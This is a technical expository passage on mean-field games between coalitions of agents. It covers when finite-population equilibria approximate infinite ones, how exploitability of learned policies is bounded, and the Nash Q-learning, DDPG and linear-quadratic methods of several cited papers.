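A small change to the reward makes the policy fail too. Suppose a team that misses the target receives a reward equal to half the fraction of its agents at node 2. Hitting the target is still best in the infinite game. But a finite team that aims for the target always misses it and has an expected reward of only 0.21, when it could get 0.5 by sending all its agents to node 2.

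### Comparison with a single deviating agent

In mean-field games, the same kind of theorem concerns a deviation by one agent, which barely changes the distributions of a large population. A whole coalition can change them substantially, so the proofs have to compare the finite and infinite games along both the original path of distributions and the new one.

Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, trace the first result of order $n^{-1/2}$ for general continuous-time games to Huang, Malhamé and Caines. They object that nearly all such results bound an agent's gain from deviating only on average, so a few agents with unusual starting states might still gain a lot. Under a strong Lipschitz condition, they bound the gain for all agents and all starting states at once. Under a more standard condition, their bound covers every agent whose starting state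 lies within a distance $n^{\delta}$ of the origin, a region that grows with $n$.

They note that the distinction disappears if the state space is compact, as it is when agents have finitely many states. Results for coalitions differ similarly in how they treat the starting distributions. Shao and colleagues average over random starting states, while the bounds of Subramanian and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues hold for every starting list of distributions.

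### Do equilibria of finite games converge?

Conversely, if the finite games have equilibria, do these equilibria approach an equilibrium of the infinite game as the coalitions grow?

Equilibria of the finite games can converge to an equilibrium of the infinite game even when that equilibrium is a poor policy for every finite coalition. This happens in the game with payoffs $p-s$ and $(2s-1)p$, where coalition 1's best target approaches 50% and its payoff rises towards 1/2 as the coalitions grow.

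The results of Guan and colleagues imply that, for zero-sum games with finitely many periods and Lipschitz rewards and transitions, the finite games' lower and upper values converge to those of the infinite game if both teams grow in a fixed ratio. If arbitrarily large finite games have equilibria, their lower and upper values agree, so the infinite game's values agree too and it has an equilibrium. Therefore, if the infinite game's values differ, all sufficiently large finite games lack an equilibrium without common randomisation. This applies to the two-stage game between Blue and Red.

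In other games, the outcome of the finite equilibria may approach a lottery that the infinite game can't reproduce. Suppose every agent of coalition 3 tosses a fair coin to choose between sites A and B. Coalitions 1 and 2 then see how many agents went to A, and each receives 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. It is an equilibrium for both to go to A if that number is even and to B if it is odd, so they meet at each site with probability 1/2, however many agents coalition 3 has. In the infinite game, exactly half of coalition 3 goes to A, so coalitions 1 and 2 have no random number to coordinate on. They can still meet by always going to one fixed site, but they would need a public signal to reproduce the lottery.

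The policies in this example reverse completely when a single agent of coalition 3 moves. If the finite-game equilibrium policies instead converge uniformly to a policy that is continuous in the distributions, and rewards and transitions are continuous, then the limit policy is an equilibrium of the infinite game from every start. This is because no central player in a finite game can gain by changing its decision rule for one period, at any list of distributions. As the coalitions grow, the sampling errors vanish and the payoffs converge, so no central player can gain from such a change in the infinite game either.

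Equicontinuity would ensure that some subsequence of the policies converges, as in the work on mean-field games that Langner and colleagues discuss. Discounted games between finite coalitions always have a stationary equilibrium with common randomisation, so a common bound on the steepness of these equilibrium policies would also yield a stationary equilibrium of the infinite game. Smooth rewards and transitions alone don't provide such a bound, since coalition 2's best response in the game above jumps at $s=1/2$ for every size of coalition 1.

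## Can computation show that a policy profile is an equilibrium?

A computation can show that a policy profile is not an equilibrium by finding one profitable deviation. To show that a profile is an equilibrium, it has to bound the gain from every possible deviation. This is straightforward in linear-quadratic games, but learning algorithms for other games usually report only the best deviation they found.

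### How to test a candidate

To test a profile, one considers each central player in turn and holds the other players' policies fixed. The player then faces a control problem without opponents, in which the other policies help determine how the distributions change. Solving this problem gives the player's best deviation and therefore the player's contribution to the exploitability.

A common coin never helps against fixed policies, so it is enough to test deterministic deviations, even if the candidate profile uses a coin.

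Exact best responses are infeasible to compute in large games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with responses found by search and reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves a policy by trial and error. The method learned to exploit an agent of the game-playing program AlphaZero. Shao and colleagues apply the same idea to coalitions by training a response for each central player.

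### Why a learned response gives only a lower bound

A learned response is one of the possible deviations, so the best deviation gains at least as much. Apart from sampling error, the estimated gain can therefore be too low but never too high. If 80% of the evaders and 50% of the pursuers go to A in the two-site game, the evader can gain 0.16 by sending all the evaders to one site. A learning algorithm that stops at sending 90% of them to one site would give an estimate of 0.07.

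This makes falling exploitability curves hard to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The opponents won about 1.0 per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The program probably improved, but a better opponent might still have found larger weaknesses, and the paper calls its figure a lower bound.

Training several responses and keeping the best one raises the bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) does this with three methods, though for a single deviating agent rather than a whole coalition. Shao and colleagues' detailed procedure instead averages the payoffs from repeated training runs. If a policy earns 9 and three learned responses earn 10, 12 and 17, averaging gives a gain of 4, while keeping the best gives 8.

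To certify an equilibrium one needs an upper bound. Suppose the others' policies are fixed and a bounded function $V$ satisfies

$$V(\mu)\;\ge\;\bar r^i(\mu,\bar a^i)+\gamma V(\mu')$$

for every list $\mu$ and every decision rule $\bar a^i$, where $\mu'$ is the next list. Then no deviation from $\mu$ can earn more than $V(\mu)$. For example, if the two-site game repeats with $\gamma=0.9$ and the pursuers always split evenly, the game's value of 2.5 satisfies the inequality as a constant $V$. In larger games the difficulty is to check the inequality everywhere and not just at the distributions that came up in training.

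*Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* obtains an upper bound for ordinary mean-field games from recorded data. Its algorithm rates possible responses optimistically and the candidate policy pessimistically, then searches for the policy with the smallest gap between the two. The guarantee assumes that the true model is among the candidate models and that the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

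### When the algorithm's policies include no equilibrium

In the two-site game with infinite coalitions, every profile without a common coin has exploitability of at least 1/4. An algorithm restricted to such profiles cannot get below 1/4 however long it trains, but an observer cannot distinguish it from an algorithm that needs more training.

An inaccurate best response can make a non-equilibrium look like an equilibrium. Suppose both coalitions split evenly. The evader's payoff is $(p-1/2)^2$, which has zero slope at $p=1/2$. A method that starts from the current policy and follows the slope stays there and finds no gain, although sending everybody to one site would give the evader 1/4.

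How the algorithm stores policies also matters. In the equilibrium with a common coin, each evader goes to A with probability 1/2, as it does under the even split. If the policy class records only the agents' individual probabilities, the equilibrium has the same representation as a profile with exploitability 1/4.

### Nash Q-learning

Shao and colleagues' first algorithm lets central players randomise over decision rules. It adapts Nash Q-learning, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman published in 2003 for games with finitely many states and actions. For each coalition, it keeps a table $Q^i(\mu,\bar a^1,\dots,\bar a^m)$ of the total the coalition expects if the central players choose these rules now and play an equilibrium afterwards.

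1. Replace the distributions and decision rules with finite grids, and fill the tables with zeros.
2. At the current list $\mu$, either choose decision rules at random, to explore, or compute an equilibrium of the stage game that the tables define and play it.
3. Observe the rewards and everybody's rules, and round the next list to a grid point $\mu'$.
4. Solve the stage game at $\mu'$. Let $\text{Nash}Q^i(\mu')$ be coalition $i$'s equilibrium payoff in it.
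5. Move the entry for the rules just played a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new estimate, and return to step 2:

$$Q^i\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q^i+\alpha\big(r^i+\gamma\,\text{Nash}Q^i(\mu')\big).$$

The tables converge to the equilibrium payoffs of the rounded game under three conditions. The algorithm must try every combination of a list and decision rules infinitely often. The fractions $\alpha$ must shrink, but not too fast ($1/n$ at the $n$-th visit works). Finally, the stage games met during learning must either all have a global optimum or all have a saddle point, and the updates must use the payoffs at that point.

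At a global optimum, every central player gets its highest possible payoff. A saddle point is an equilibrium in which no player is worse off if others deviate. Zero-sum games meet the saddle-point condition, because a player who deviates from its optimal policy can only help its opponent. If the tables start at zero and use the same fractions, they remain negatives of each other, so every stage game is zero-sum.

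Most other games don't meet the condition. In the game between the two traffic firms, each firm does best if its rival stays off the narrow road, and both can't have that at once, so there is no global optimum. There is no saddle point either. At the equilibrium, each firm sends two thirds of its cars down the narrow road and firm 1's average trip takes 47 minutes, but it would take 53 if firm 2 sent all its cars that way.

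The condition is also hard to check in advance because it concerns the stage games that unfinished tables define. It is included because an equilibrium payoff can jump when the table changes slightly, so a small error could cause a large one in the next update. Shao and colleagues say that the algorithm seems to work well in practice even when the condition fails.

Size is a separate obstacle. In the earlier example with three positions and a grid of 0.1, each table would need about $3.6\times10^{14}$ entries.

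### The error from rounding

A second theorem compares the learned tables with the true equilibrium payoffs $\bar Q^i_*$ of the game without rounding. After enough training, the error is at most

$$\epsilon+C_1\epsilon_A+C_2\epsilon_S,$$

where $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes, and $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_S$ are the largest distances from a decision rule or a list of distributions to the nearest grid point. The constants are

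$$C_1=\frac{L_r+\gamma L_vL_Fm}{1-\gamma},\qquad C_2=\frac{\gamma L_v}{1-\gamma}+L_r+\gamma L_vL_F.$$

Here $L_r$, $L_F$ and $L_v$ bound how fast the reward, the next list and the equilibrium total can change. For two coalitions with $\gamma=0.9$, $L_r=L_F=1$ and $L_v=10$, these formulas give $C_1=190$ and $C_2=100$. The grid of 0.1 above has $\epsilon_A=0.4$ and $\epsilon_S\approx0.27$, so the bound is about 103. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the totals lie between −10 and 10, so no error could exceed 20 even without this bound.

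The theorem also assumes a unique deterministic profile that is a global optimum of every stage game, so the bound doesn't cover competitive games, including the zero-sum games for which the tables converge.

### The deep-learning variant

The second algorithm of Shao and colleagues is based on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and uses no grids or stage games. It trains two neural networks, an actor and a critic, for each central player. The actor takes the list of distributions and returns a decision rule. The critic estimates the coalition's total from the list and that coalition's own rule. During training, the algorithm adds noise to the rules, stores the results, and repeatedly draws on this record to correct the critic. It then adjusts the actor toward rules with better estimated totals.

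The critic doesn't take the rivals' rules as an input, so their behaviour is effectively part of its environment. But the rivals are learning too, and the stored record includes their earlier behaviour. Shao and colleagues have no proof that the algorithm converges.

Each actor learns one deterministic function from lists to decision rules. Agents can still randomise privately, but a central player can't make one random choice for its whole coalition, so the algorithm has no equilibrium to converge to in the two-site game. The networks are also continuous functions, so they can't represent the jumps that some equilibria need. For example, when the pursuers move first in that game, no continuous rule for the evaders is part of an equilibrium.

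### What the experiments found

Shao and colleagues tested Nash Q-learning on one small game and the deep-learning variant on three larger ones. In the baselines, each central player saw only its own coalition's distribution. The table gives the average estimated gain per central player.

| Game | Size | Baseline | New algorithm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching** | 2 coalitions, 3 positions | 2,355 | 471 | 80% |
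| **Four rooms** | 2 coalitions, 4 rooms of 25 cells | 3.13 | 2.16 | 31% |
| **Predator and prey** | 4 coalitions, 25 cells | 131 | 38.8 | 71% |
| **Target shapes** | 2 coalitions, 24 open cells | 2.69 | 1.39 | 48% |

Their definition of exploitability is the sum of the gains, so it would be twice these figures, or four times for predator and prey. The rows can't be meaningfully compared without the scale of the rewards.

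In the matching game, coalition 1 is penalized heavily for moving and slightly for overlapping with coalition 2, while coalition 2 wants to have the same distribution as coalition 1. Shao and colleagues report an approximate equilibrium after about 4,000 episodes (runs of the game), with slight fluctuations afterwards. Coalition 2 loses 1,414 per period if the coalitions are at two different positions, so a gain of 471 is equivalent to correcting the position of a third of its agents for one period. This game fails the convergence condition. It has no global optimum, because coalition 1 would like coalition 2 to leave, and the expected equilibrium isn't a saddle point, because coalition 2 does worse if coalition 1 moves away.

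In the four-room game, both coalitions want to spread out and avoid each other, and coalition 2 is also penalized for passing through doors. The networks take 200 numbers as input, and training took up to seven days for 50,000 episodes. If both coalitions were spread evenly throughout, each would earn about 0.85 per period, or 34 over the 40 periods without discounting. The remaining gain of 2.16 is about 6% of that. The baseline's gain is about 9%, so hiding the rival's distribution made only a modest difference.

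In the predator-prey game, coalition 1 chases coalition 2, which chases coalition 3, which chases coalition 4. Exploitability fell towards zero but kept fluctuating between 0 and 100. A predator earns 100 per period when its whole population and its prey's are in the same cell, but only 4 when both are spread evenly over the grid. Over the 21 periods, an even spread would give coalition 1 a discounted total of about 76 before moving costs. The average gain from deviating, 38.8, is about half of that, so the profile isn't very close to an equilibrium by this comparison.

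In the fourth game, each coalition tries to form a given shape in its own corner while avoiding the other coalition. The penalty for complete overlap in a single cell is 5 per period, and the remaining gain of 1.39 is a little over a quarter of that.

These numbers show that the new algorithms produce policies that are harder to exploit than the baselines, at least for the learned responses, but they are weaker evidence that the policies form an equilibrium. Shao and colleagues used DDPG to train both the policies and the responses in the three larger games, so both rounds of training may miss the same profitable deviations, although they checked many training settings. They also tested only three to five starting lists per game.

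None of the larger games poses the difficulty of the two-site game. Agents' movements don't depend on the distributions, and the rewards for spreading out or avoiding overlap are concave in a coalition's own distribution. If the penalty for moving is proportional to the number of agents who move and the distance to a target shape is convex, the existence theorem for open-loop policies guarantees an equilibrium without a common coin from any start. In the predator-prey game, the reward for avoiding overlap is linear. With two cells, it is the payoff from the original matrix game minus 1, without the variance terms that cause the difficulty in the two-site game.

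### A test against a known value

*Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025) tests the DDPG variant on a game with a known solution. Two teams play rock-paper-scissors, and in each period an agent can keep its choice or switch from rock to paper, paper to scissors, or scissors to rock. All Blue agents start on rock and all Red agents on paper. Red's best first move is to keep two thirds of its agents on paper and switch one third to scissors. A Blue agent can then only be on rock or paper, and either gives it −1/3 on average. From the next period on, both teams can spread evenly over the three choices, which gives 0, so the value is −1/3, excluding the fixed loss at the start.

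| Algorithm | Blue's average reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG variant | 3.774 | 61 hours |
| MF-MAPPO | −0.331 | 2.3 hours |

Under the DDPG variant, Blue's reward is far above the value, so Red could gain at least 4.1 by switching to its optimal policy. Jeloka and colleagues attribute this failure to the critic, which takes only its own team's rule into account. The critic in their own algorithm, MF-MAPPO, takes only the two distributions as input. They train in a simulator with finitely many agents. They show that the policy gradients approach those of the infinite game as the teams grow, but this doesn't imply that following the gradients leads to an equilibrium.

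A payoff close to the value doesn't show that a policy profile is an equilibrium either. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, two players who always choose rock each get 0, the value of the game, but either could win every round by switching to paper. Jeloka and colleagues therefore also checked that the distributions under MF-MAPPO follow the optimal path.

Five algorithms were each used to train a Blue and a Red policy for a battlefield game with no known solution, and the resulting teams of 100 agents played each other. Blue tries to reach target cells and Red tries to stop it. When both teams used MF-MAPPO, Blue scored 76.3. None of the other four Blue policies scored higher against that Red team, and none of the other four Red policies held that Blue team to a lower score. The pair is therefore an equilibrium of the game in which each side may choose only among its five trained policies.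 In the full game, an agent's risk of being put out of action depends on both teams' distributions, so the existence theorem for zero-sum games doesn't apply.

### Linear-quadratic games

Exact tests are possible when dynamics are linear and costs are quadratic. If the other central players use linear policies, the remaining player faces a standard linear-quadratic control problem. Solving a single Riccati equation gives the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, linear or not, so one can compute the exploitability up to rounding error.

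For games over finitely many periods, uz Zaman, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Independent RL for Cooperative-Competitive Agents*, derive the equilibrium from coupled Riccati equations. It exists and is unique if a certain matrix is invertible in every period. The diagonal of this matrix measures how a central player's action affects its own marginal cost, and the other entries measure the effect of its rivals' actions. In the earlier game where each coalition wants to end up twice as far out as the other, the corresponding matrix at $T=1$ is

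$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is zero, and the game has no open-loop equilibrium.

Learning the equilibrium by trial and error is harder than checking it. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (2019) shows that the simplest method, policy gradient, can fail. In a one-shot example with two players, suppose player $i$ minimises $u_i^2+4u_iu_j$. The only equilibrium is $u_1=u_2=0$. If the players start at 0.1 and −0.1 and each repeatedly moves downhill by 0.1 times the slope of its cost in its own action, both actions grow in size by 20% per step, because each player's slope responds more to the rival's action than to its own.

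*Linear-Quadratic Zero-Sum Mean-Field Type Games* (2020) develops gradient methods for two central players with opposed interests, for a known model and for one available only through a simulator. The algorithm of uz Zaman and colleagues allows any number of teams, whose interests may be only partly opposed. It learns the policies for the last period, fixes them, and works backward one period at a time, so each step is a problem with quadratic costs. The error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration if the weight on effort is large enough compared with the effect of effort on later costs. With two teams and one-dimensional states, that weight must be at least $\sqrt2\,B^2P$, where $B$ is the effect of an action on the state and $P$ is the weight of the next state in future costs.

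In their experiment with two teams of 1,000 agents and two periods, the algorithm approached the exact equilibrium, while a gradient method that trained all periods at once was slow and erratic. They also prove that when finite teams play the infinite-population game's equilibrium, a team can gain at most order $1/M$ by deviating, where $M$ is the size of the smallest team. This bound is better than the general $1/\sqrt N$ bound because, with quadratic costs, sampling error affects the cost through the variance of a team's average.
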